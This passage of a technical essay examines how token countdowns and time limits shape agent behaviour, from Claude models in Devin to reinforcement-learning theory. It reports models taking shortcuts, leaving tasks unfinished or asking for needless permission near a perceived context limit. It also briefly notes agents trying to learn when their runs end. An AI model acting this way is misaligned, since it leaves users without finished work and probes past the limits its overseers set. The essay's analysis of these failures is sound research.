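In commercial products, a language-model agent's usable lifetime often depends on its *context window* (the text it can hold at once) rather than on a fixed number of turns or seconds. Anthropic counts everything in a session towards this limit, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results of tool calls, and the model's reasoning and replies. A coding agent that opens 40 files of 5,000 tokens each would fill a 200,000-token window.

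When the context window fills, developers can use *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. Without compaction or a similar method, the model stops, even in the middle of a task. In the terms used for the walking robots, a full window is a truncation if the agent can continue from a summary and a termination if it can't. A model given only the number of tokens left has no way to distinguish the two, and so has no basis for choosing between finishing quickly and continuing to work.

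### What the model sees

The updates described earlier, such as "165000 remaining", come from a feature Anthropic calls *context awareness*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, and the later Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 all have it. Anthropic's servers add the messages, so developers don't have to switch the feature on. The stated limit is 200,000 tokens for the two older models and a million for the two newer ones.

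Each update on the remaining tokens goes out of date as the model writes. If the model reads that 165,000 tokens remain and then reasons for 20,000 tokens before its next tool call, it has 145,000 left. A model that relies on the latest update will therefore tend to overestimate how many tokens it has left.

Anthropic reasons that a model can manage a long task better if it knows how many tokens it has left. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* presents this token count along with two tools, one that clears old tool results and one that lets the model save notes to files. On an internal test of multi-step searches, clearing old results improved performance by 29%, and using both tools improved it by 39%. Neither figure measures the benefit of the token count.

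Many of Anthropic's newer models, including Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5, don't receive these updates. The documentation gives no reason. Developers who want those models to see a countdown can set a task budget.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

Cognition sells Devin, an agent that plans, writes and tests software. Its report *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes Sonnet 4.5 as the first model the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its progress unprompted and became more decisive about making fixes to finish the task.

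This would be sensible if the session were really about to end. But when the model believed it was near the limit, it also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition and Anthropic both call this "context anxiety". The term describes the behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything.

The model also ran many tool calls in parallel early in the context window, which uses up tokens quickly, and became more cautious near the limit. It wrote more notes to files as the limit approached, sometimes using more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Cognition tried relying on these notes instead of its own summarising system, but performance fell because the notes left out important details.

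The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left but stated its estimates very precisely. Cognition doesn't say how large the error was or how it obtained the estimates. The error is surprising because Anthropic's updates should have given the model nearly the right number, and an outdated update would have made its estimate too high.

Cognition first tried to override the behaviour with instructions. Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough, so the company added more at the end. It then found that changing the size of the model's context window worked well.

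The rebuilt Devin scored 12% higher than the old version on Cognition's own tests and ran twice as fast. These figures compare a new model in a redesigned agent with the previous product, so they don't show how much work Devin had left undone by wrapping up early or how much of it the fixes recovered. Cognition did not publish a comparison of the same tasks with and without the reminders.

### A larger window than the agent can use

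In 2025, some customers could use a trial million-token context window with Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. Cognition turned it on for Devin but capped use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, which Cognition attributes to the model's belief that it had plenty of room.

If the updates followed the larger window, as Anthropic describes for its current million-token models, the model would have seen these figures:

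| Tokens used | Remaining with the usual window | Remaining with the larger window |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 950,000 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 850,000 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 810,000 |

The figures in the last column overstate the tokens available to Devin by 800,000. Devin still worked better with them, because the model reacted badly when it thought a limit was close. But a model that believes these figures has no reason to save its progress before the real cap, so the surrounding software has to intervene at the right moment.

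The model's belief about how much room it had left explains the workaround's success better than the amount of text it was holding. Anthropic reports that models become less accurate and recall less as the context window fills, a problem it calls *context rot*. This could make an agent careless near the limit even if it didn't know how much room was left. With Devin's cap, however, the shortcuts went away even though the model could still accumulate up to 200,000 tokens, as before. The evidence is weak, since Cognition gives no measurements and the trial setting may have changed more than the displayed limit.

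If an agent acts on how much time it believes is left, it can do worse with a wrong signal than with none. In the Queue of Cars task with a 20-step limit, for example, a faulty countdown might always read so low that overtaking looks better than staying in the queue. The car would then overtake at every step and reach the exit only 35% of the time, compared with 75% for a car with no countdown that always stays in the queue.

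Token countdowns can be wrong in practice too. In Anthropic's task budgets, each new user request starts with a fresh budget, but the countdown still subtracts earlier conversation that remains in the window. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and 40,000 tokens of earlier conversation, the countdown for the new request would start at about 60,000.

The opposite error can happen when a developer's own software shortens the conversation. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has spent 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget, so its next countdown should start from 83,000. If the developer doesn't pass on that figure, the countdown starts again from 128,000, and the agent may plan more work than the budget allows.

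### Fresh starts and a change of model

An engineer at Anthropic encountered the same behaviour in a system that builds whole applications over several hours. With Sonnet 4.5, compaction alone did not stop the model from wrapping up early. The engineer's team instead used *context resets*, in which the software clears the window and starts a new agent with written notes on the previous agent's progress and the next steps. The resets helped, but they made the system slower and more complicated and used extra tokens. They also worked only if the notes contained everything the next agent needed.

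Compaction also frees space, so the number of tokens left doesn't fully explain why resets worked better. The engineer attributes the difference to compaction not giving the agent a clean slate. For example, a summary may still show that the session has been long, and the agent may treat that as a sign to finish. The agent may also start wrapping up before compaction.

When the engineer switched to Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour largely disappeared. The system no longer needed resets and could run as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying that the behaviour "was gone" and that the resets had become unnecessary overhead. Neither account reports how often either model wrapped up early, so it isn't clear whether Opus 4.5 still did so occasionally.

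The reason for the change is also unclear. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.5 differently, or the model may not have received the same signal. The documentation doesn't list Opus 4.5 among the models that receive token updates or among those that don't. If it saw no countdown, its better behaviour wouldn't show that it could handle one.

These accounts also do not establish how Sonnet 4.5 acquired the habit. Its training may have included token limits and given no reward for unfinished work, which would favour finishing early. It may also have learned the habit from ordinary text about deadlines, or from training examples in which a low token count preceded a summary. Cognition infers from the model's note-taking and tool use that Anthropic trained it to manage its context, but Cognition observed only the finished model.

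Commercial interests may have shaped both companies' accounts. Cognition was announcing a new version of Devin, and Anthropic's account makes its newer model look better. But Anthropic had little to gain by reporting a fault in Sonnet 4.5, and Cognition found the same fault in a separate product. This makes it credible that the behaviour occurs in real use, although two reports without control groups can't show how often it occurs or how much harm it does.

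A controlled test could give every run the same tasks and 200,000-token limit but vary the countdown. One group of runs would have no countdown, one a correct countdown, one a countdown that reads 50,000 tokens too low, and one a countdown for a million-token window. If agents with the same amount of text in context wrapped up earlier when the countdown showed a lower number, researchers could separate the effect of the countdown from context rot.

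### Models released in 2026

Anthropic's guidance now gives this behaviour less prominence, but *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, still warns that Claude may try to wrap up work as it approaches the context limit. The same warning appeared in Anthropic's 2025 guidance, so its presence alone is weak evidence about newer models.

The guide suggests telling the model that the software will compact its context automatically, so it should not stop early, and asking it to save its progress before the window refreshes. These instructions leave the token count unchanged but explain what will happen when it runs out. In reinforcement learning terms, they describe the approaching end as a truncation, which the model should prepare for without abandoning the task.

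The evidence is more specific for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or cuts its own work short. This happens most often when the developer's software shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic calls these cases rare but gives no rates.

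Anthropic first recommends not showing the model its remaining context count. If the software has to show it, Anthropic suggests also telling the model that it has ample context left and should continue. Developers would have to make sure this is true, because a model that believes it near a real limit could run out of context before saving its work.

The same guide describes another kind of early stopping that may be unrelated to a countdown. Late in a long session, Fable 5 sometimes announces its next step and then ends its turn without taking it, or asks for permission it doesn't need. A user could easily blame the context limit. Reports of premature stopping therefore need to include the model's estimate of its remaining context, as well as when it stopped.

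Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026. The suggested instructions in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still tell the model not to stop on account of a long context or session. This line is part of a longer passage about finishing autonomous work, and the guide doesn't report how the model behaves without it. Anthropic may have seen the problem again or kept the line as a precaution. AgentTime found that Fable 5.1 often stopped before a long requested time was up, but this doesn't settle the question because the benchmark varied the requested working time, not the room left in the context window.

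Anthropic advises developers to hide context counts from Fable 5, but it also offers task budgets, which show the same model a countdown. A task budget is suitable when a developer wants to limit spending and wants the model to do less as the budget runs down, finishing with a report instead of being cut off partway through an action. The model's reasoning also becomes shorter as the budget shrinks. A context count gives the model a similar warning, but in a session with automatic compaction the developer wants it to keep working.

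To choose a task budget, Anthropic recommends first measuring how many tokens the agent uses without one. Developers can then start with a budget that would cover 99% of the measured tasks and test larger and smaller values. Comparing these runs with the runs without a budget helps show whether the countdown makes the agent more efficient or only makes it stop sooner. The reports about Devin and Anthropic's own application builder don't include this comparison.

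Even when the count is hidden, an agent may estimate its remaining time from the length of its transcript or look for the information elsewhere. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 2026 investigation by Von Arx and colleagues, which reported that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs tried to learn when their runs would end.

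## Costs of a time feature, and when to leave it out

A wrong countdown can be worse than none, but even an accurate one has drawbacks. The agent has more to learn, and it may come to rely on the countdown instead of its other observations, or prepare for an end that doesn't come.

### Learning each step separately

In a task with 100 positions and 5 actions, a Q-learning agent without a time feature has a table of 500 entries. If it keeps a separate table for each of 1,000 steps, it has 500,000 entries and can update each one at most once per episode.

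VP and Bhatnagar (2021), in *Finite Horizon Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning with one table per step reaches the correct values, but it can be slow. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the number of samples that guarantees a good result with this method is T times the lowest achievable, where T is the number of steps in an episode. A method that first estimates the rules of the environment and then plans with them achieves the lowest number.

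Much of this work is unnecessary if the rules and rewards stay the same throughout the episode. An agent that treats the step number as an ordinary part of the state has to learn from scratch that oiling dry joints works as well at step 400 as at step 401. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out that such an agent doesn't even use the fact that step 401 always follows step 400, though designers usually assume the agent has this information. Harada objected to this waste in 1997.

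Harada's algorithm, Q_T-learning, avoids this by considering several times at once, as Pardo and colleagues describe it. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, give a modern version of the idea. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates its estimates for every possible number of steps left, k, from 1 to T:

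Q(s, a, k) ← Q(s, a, k) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, k−1) − Q(s, a, k) ]

where α sets the size of the update, the maximum is over the next action a′, and every value with no steps left is 0. The agent may have been at step 400 when it took the action, but it learns what the action would have been worth at any other step.

The Last Moment problem has only three transitions: staying in A, jumping to B and remaining in B. With a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent that learns each step separately has 2,999 entries to visit, while an agent that shares experience across steps needs to see each transition only once. It can then work up from k = 1 to calculate the correct value for every number of steps left.

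Sharing reduces the experience an agent needs, but not the computation. De Asis and colleagues note that storage and the number of updates per step grow in proportion to the longest horizon, though a computer can run the updates in parallel. An agent that only evaluates a fixed policy can also skip most of the intermediate horizons, which cuts the work for a 900-step horizon from 900 operations per step to 59. This is harder when the agent is also improving its policy, because it then needs to know the best action at every horizon.

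Separate estimates for each horizon can also prevent runaway errors. Ordinary bootstrapping updates a value function from its own estimates, and with neural networks the errors can feed back and grow without limit. In the method above, each estimate bootstraps only from the one for the next shorter horizon, so this loop doesn't arise unless the horizons share network weights.

Sharing across times fails if the rules or rewards change during the episode. A household whose wage halves in period 11 can't use its pay in period 3 to learn what an hour of work will earn in period 15. Pardo and colleagues say they didn't use Harada's approach because they wanted to allow for such changes.

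An agent can also learn faster by planning less far ahead, though this can make it miss actions whose benefits come much later. *Fast Non-Episodic Finite-Horizon RL with K-Step Lookahead Thresholding* deals with problems that happen only once, such as a course of medical treatment, so the agent can't practise over many episodes. Its algorithm looks only a few steps ahead and chooses actions whose estimated value exceeds a threshold. As an example of what a short lookahead can miss, a robot that compared its options by undiscounted reward over only the next 50 steps would never stop to oil its joints if oiling them took more than 50 steps to make up for the lost time.

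### What the theory says about the cost

*Regret* is a standard measure of how much an agent loses while it learns. It is the total reward the best policy would have earned over all training episodes, minus what the agent earned. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved lower limits on it for tasks with S states, A actions and at most one point of reward per step. In the hardest tasks, no algorithm can keep its regret over K episodes below a constant multiple of

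√(T³ · S · A · K) if the rules may change from step to step

√(T² · S · A · K) if the rules stay the same

The first is larger by a factor of √T, or about 32 for a 1,000-step episode. The extra factor comes from rules that change with time, not from giving the agent a clock, since the best policy may depend on the time in both cases.

In the tasks used for the proof, the agent waits as long as it likes, then walks down a branching path and picks an action at the end. Nearly every choice leads to a reward half the time, but one action, at the end of one path and at one particular step, has slightly better odds. To find it, the agent has to search roughly T × S × A combinations of step, state and action. If the step made no difference, there would be only about S × A.

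When the rules stay the same, even the remaining dependence on T is mostly a matter of scale, because longer episodes offer more reward to lose. In *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) limited the total reward in an episode to one point and designed an algorithm whose guaranteed regret doesn't grow with T, although its policy may choose different actions at different steps. The guarantee is poor for large tasks because the regret bound grows with S to the power 4.5. They also cite an earlier algorithm whose regret depends much less on S and grows only with powers of the logarithm of T.

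Despite these results, a time-blind agent can do worse than a time-aware one. In the three-step Last Moment problem, a time-blind agent earns at least one point less per episode than the best policy, however long it trains. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while a good time-aware learner's grows only with the square root of that number.

The results also don't show how quickly a neural network will learn, because they concern tables and worst cases. A network treats the time feature as one more input, and what it learns at one step usually carries over to similar times. In Pardo and colleagues' control tasks, agents with and without the time feature often improved equally fast at first, so the extra input did not obviously slow learning. But a network can also carry over too much. Tanskanen's trained workers applied too much of what they had learned about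 one year to the next, and missed sharp changes just before retirement.

### Memorising a timed routine

An agent that learns a fixed schedule of actions from its clock is using *open-loop* control, while a *closed-loop* controller adjusts its actions to what it observes. An open-loop policy can score well if every training episode is the same, but it may fail when something unexpected happens.

SB3 Contrib's time-feature component has a test mode for detecting whether an agent is following a memorised schedule. Designers train the agent with a normal countdown, then hold the feature constant and check whether the agent can still do the task. An agent that follows a memorised schedule should fail badly, because its place in the schedule never advances.

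The component's documentation gives the constant as 0, which would mean that no time is left, but the code sets it to 1, which means that all the time is left. An agent that uses its clock may behave very differently in the two cases, so the value should be chosen with care.

If an agent's score drops when the time feature is altered, its actions depend on that feature. The drop doesn't prove that the agent has memorised a sequence of actions, because an agent that uses the clock properly will also do worse. With a 20-step limit in Queue of Cars, the best policy takes full account of the car's position and reaches the exit 87% of the time. If its countdown always showed 20 steps left, it would never overtake, and its success rate would fall to 75%.

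A network can also learn to depend on an input it doesn't need. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this with one sensor on simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. They trained agents with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm, and found that scores fell quickly when they added noise to the sensor after training or fixed its reading at a constant value. But agents trained with noise on that sensor did well, so its reading wasn't essential. A time feature could become an unnecessary dependency in the same way.

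If the score doesn't drop, the agent isn't following a schedule driven by the time feature. It could still be following one driven by something else that changes steadily, such as its distance from the start.

A more direct test is to leave the time feature as it is and change the situation, by starting the robot in an unfamiliar pose or pushing it halfway through the episode. An agent that has memorised a routine will continue as though nothing had happened, while one that uses its observations will try to recover. Making the same changes during training also discourages memorisation, because no fixed sequence of actions can succeed from many different starting points.

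### How far a fixed routine can go

Raffin and colleagues also measured how well a robot can move with no observations at all. Their controller gives each joint a target position that swings back and forth:

target = a · sin(θ + φ) + b

where θ advances with time, and a, φ and b set the size, timing and centre of the swing. The phase θ can advance at different speeds in the two halves of the cycle. The researchers tuned about a dozen numbers by trial and error, and could then have worked out every target before the robot moved.

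On five simulated robots, including the Hopper, this controller scored about as well as PPO with 800 times fewer parameters, but it did not match SAC's best scores. Random pushes lowered its scores, as expected, since it can't sense them.

SAC's policy was faster than the fixed rhythm in simulation but slower on a physical four-legged robot. Its speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot because it produced rapid, jerky commands, while the fixed rhythm's speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. Open-loop control therefore isn't always the more fragile option, although SAC was trained without the random variation that designers often use to prepare a policy for real hardware.

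A good score on these walking tasks is therefore weak evidence either that an agent uses its senses or that an agent with a countdown has memorised a routine. To walk by the countdown alone, a network would have to turn a number that falls slowly from 1 to 0 into dozens of identical strides. The joint angles show the position within each stride more directly.

*Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021) compares an agent that observes its surroundings with an otherwise identical one that receives only the step number. Earlier work had suggested that acting on the step number alone could speed up learning, but it did not do so on the study's more complex manipulation tasks.

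### Running past the end

A policy trained with a fixed time limit may be useless beyond that limit. A user who ran the diving Hopper for an hour would probably see it hop well for 300 steps and then throw itself to the ground.

The time feature can also take values outside the range seen in training. SB3 Contrib's countdown has no lower limit, so if a 1,000-step episode continued to step 1,200, the feature would be −0.2. The component also assumes a limit of 1,000 steps if neither the environment nor the designer supplies one. In a task with no limit, it would therefore add an unnecessary countdown that falls below zero after step 1,000.

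A designer who has only a time-limited policy can try holding the countdown at a fixed value, so that the agent always acts as though the end were equally far away. This can work because discounting shrinks the value of distant rewards, which is also why agents can often ignore distant deadlines. With γ at 0.99 and at most one point of reward per step, all the reward beyond the next 100 steps is worth up to about 37 points, but the reward beyond the next 500 is worth at most 0.66.

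If the countdown is held constant, its value should be one the agent often saw in the middle of an episode. The robot starts every training episode standing still, so the agent has rarely seen a full countdown while the robot is in full stride. Holding the countdown at half the episode length avoids this problem. The method can still fail if the best action depends on the exact number of steps left, as when choosing between two jobs that pay on different schedules.

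### Emptied batteries and terminal values

An agent that is given its remaining time has no incentive to preserve anything that will be useful only after the episode ends. This is appropriate when nothing after that point matters, but not when the designers have simply divided a continuing task into episodes.

Suppose an agent manages a home battery, and each training episode lasts one day. Shortly before midnight the battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours, which the agent can sell for 12 pence each. The household will need that electricity in the morning, when it costs 25 pence per kilowatt-hour, and the battery can't be recharged more cheaply before then. If the reward stops at midnight, the agent sells everything for £1.20, and the household pays £2.50 to replace it in the morning. An agent that manages a shop's stock would let it run down every night for the same reason.

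The remedy is a *terminal value*, an extra reward that depends on the state in which the episode ends. Backward induction then starts from this value instead of zero. VP and Bhatnagar build it into Q-learning by fixing the last table at the terminal values (terminal costs in their version). Each earlier table learns from the one after it, so the value of the final state affects decisions throughout the episode.

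In the battery example, the right terminal value is 25 pence per kilowatt-hour. The agent then keeps its charge at midnight and still sells whenever the price is above 25 pence. If the designers set the value too low, at 10 pence, the agent keeps emptying the battery. If they set it too high, at 40 pence, the agent buys electricity at an evening peak of 30 pence and stores it for the morning, when it is worth only 25 pence.

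A constant value per unit is often too simple. The last few units of charge that fill a battery may be worth less than the first few, and a robot that finishes upright is worth far more than one that finishes mid-fall. Ideally, the terminal value of each state would be the return the agent could earn by continuing from it. Designers rarely know this return in advance, but the agent can learn it.

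### Bootstrapping through the time limit

In a time-unlimited task, bootstrapping at the cut-off uses the agent's own estimates as terminal values. Pardo and colleagues call this method *partial-episode bootstrapping*. It starts from the observation that the value of a state in an endless task has two parts, the reward before the cut-off and the value of wherever the agent is when the cut-off comes:

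v(s) = expected value of [ reward up to step T + γ^(T−t) · v(state at step T) ]

where t is the current step and the rewards carry their usual discount weights. For a one-step update, the target is

r, if the task itself has ended, for example because the robot fell

r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit

The training code still resets the simulation at the time limit, but the agent learns as though the task continued. The agent doesn't need a time feature, because its objective no longer depends on when the reset happens.

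The effect is easy to calculate for the steadily walking robot with γ at 0.99. If the code treats the time limit as a real ending, a time-blind agent sees one step in T end the episode, so its estimate settles where

v = 1 + 0.99 · (1 − 1/T) · v

| Training episode | Value if the limit counts as an ending | Value with bootstrapping at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 34 | 100 |
| 300 steps | 75 | 100 |
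| 1,000 steps | 91 | 100 |

If every state had the same error, the agent would still choose the right actions. But in most tasks, cut-offs are more common in some states than in others, and those states look worse to the agent than they are.

Pardo and colleagues first tried the method on their Two-Goal Gridworld, again with episodes of three steps. With bootstrapping at the limit, a cell four moves from the 50-point goal is worth 44.6 points instead of 12.0, and the agent learned to head for the more valuable goal from anywhere on the grid. It could learn this without completing a long journey in training because episodes started in random cells, which let the value estimates spread outwards from the goal one cell at a time.

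They then trained PPO agents on the Hopper and a two-legged walker, and tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped at the limit clearly outperformed standard ones, including standard agents trained in longer, 1,000-step episodes. On the Hopper, an agent learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. That is thousands of times longer than a training episode, which the paper gives as 200 steps in the introduction and 300 in the description of the experiment.

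The million-step run is better evidence of endurance than the scores. Pardo and colleagues scored these tests by discounted reward with γ = 0.99, which gives a reward 1,000 steps away a weight of about 0.00004, so an agent that fell at step 2,000 would score almost the same as one that never fell.

A third task has no natural ending. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. When the cube arrives, the agent earns one point and the target moves to a new random place. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The agents with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard agents. One likely reason is that a standard agent rarely earns a reward after the first target, so it has little incentive to reach that target in a way that helps with the next.

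### Old experience and false endings

Many algorithms use *experience replay*, which means they store past transitions and reuse them in later updates. Zhang and Sutton had found that storing too many transitions could seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues suspected that badly handled time limits were partly responsible.

The paper repeats an earlier experiment in which a Q-learning agent navigates a difficult grid, losing one point per step, with episodes limited to 200 steps. As before, performance fell rapidly as the replay buffer grew. When the agent bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned much faster and the buffer's size made almost no difference. The paper gives the discount factor as 1 in the text but 0.99 in the figure caption, which makes the experiment harder to reproduce exactly.

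False endings are especially misleading in this task because the agent loses a point at every step. Without discounting, an agent 40 steps from the goal can expect to lose 40 more points. If the time limit stops the episode there and the code treats it as a real ending, the agent records no further loss, so being cut off looks better than continuing.

Early in training, the agent wanders and runs out of time in many places. A large replay buffer keeps those transitions long after the agent has learned to avoid such delays. With bootstrapping at the time limit, they remain valid because each one records only what an action led to, and the rules of the grid haven't changed. Pardo and colleagues state that a time feature would also solve the problem, but they tested only bootstrapping.

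### Limits of partial-episode bootstrapping

The method depends on how accurate the agent's estimate is for the state at the cut-off. If every episode starts in the same place and ends after 50 steps, the agent never learns what lies 100 steps away, so its estimate at the limit is a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes in varied states, so that some episodes continue past the states where others stop.

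In a time-unlimited task, adding a countdown can undermine bootstrapping at the time limit. Suppose an agent keeps a separate table of values for each number of steps left. No action ever follows the state with zero steps left, so the agent never updates that table. If its entries started at zero, bootstrapping from them is the same as treating the limit as a real ending, and the agent learns to plan for an end that doesn't exist. A neural network would instead extrapolate from other times, which may be no better. Leaving the countdown out avoids this problem and saves an input.

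### Choosing what to show the agent

Whether to include a clock depends mainly on how the task ends in use, not on how long the training episodes are. Even with a real deadline, a clock may be unnecessary because the best action barely depends on the time, as with the soft robotic neck, or because the deadline is so distant that discounting makes its effect negligible. In those cases, designers can train the agent with and without the clock and leave it out if the scores match.

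An endless task may still need some measure of time if its rules follow a cycle. The battery agent should observe the time of day, because prices depend on it, but not a countdown to midnight, which it could treat as the time left in the task. Whether midnight acts as an ending depends on the objective. If the agent bootstraps from the first state of the next day when the clock passes midnight, the time of day only helps it predict prices.

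| How the task ends in use | What to show the agent | What to count after the last training step |
|---|---|---|
| At the same step every time | Elapsed or remaining time | Nothing, or a terminal value if the final state has some worth |
| At a step that varies but is known in advance | Remaining time, or elapsed time and the limit | Nothing, or a terminal value |
| At random, with a constant chance per step | No clock | Nothing after a real ending; the estimated value of the next state after a training cut-off |
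| At random, with a chance that changes over time | Elapsed time | Nothing after a real ending; the estimated value of the next state after a training cut-off |
| Never, with constant rules | No clock | The estimated value of the next state |
| Never, with rules that follow a cycle | Position in the cycle, such as the time of day | The estimated value of the next state, at the next point in the cycle |
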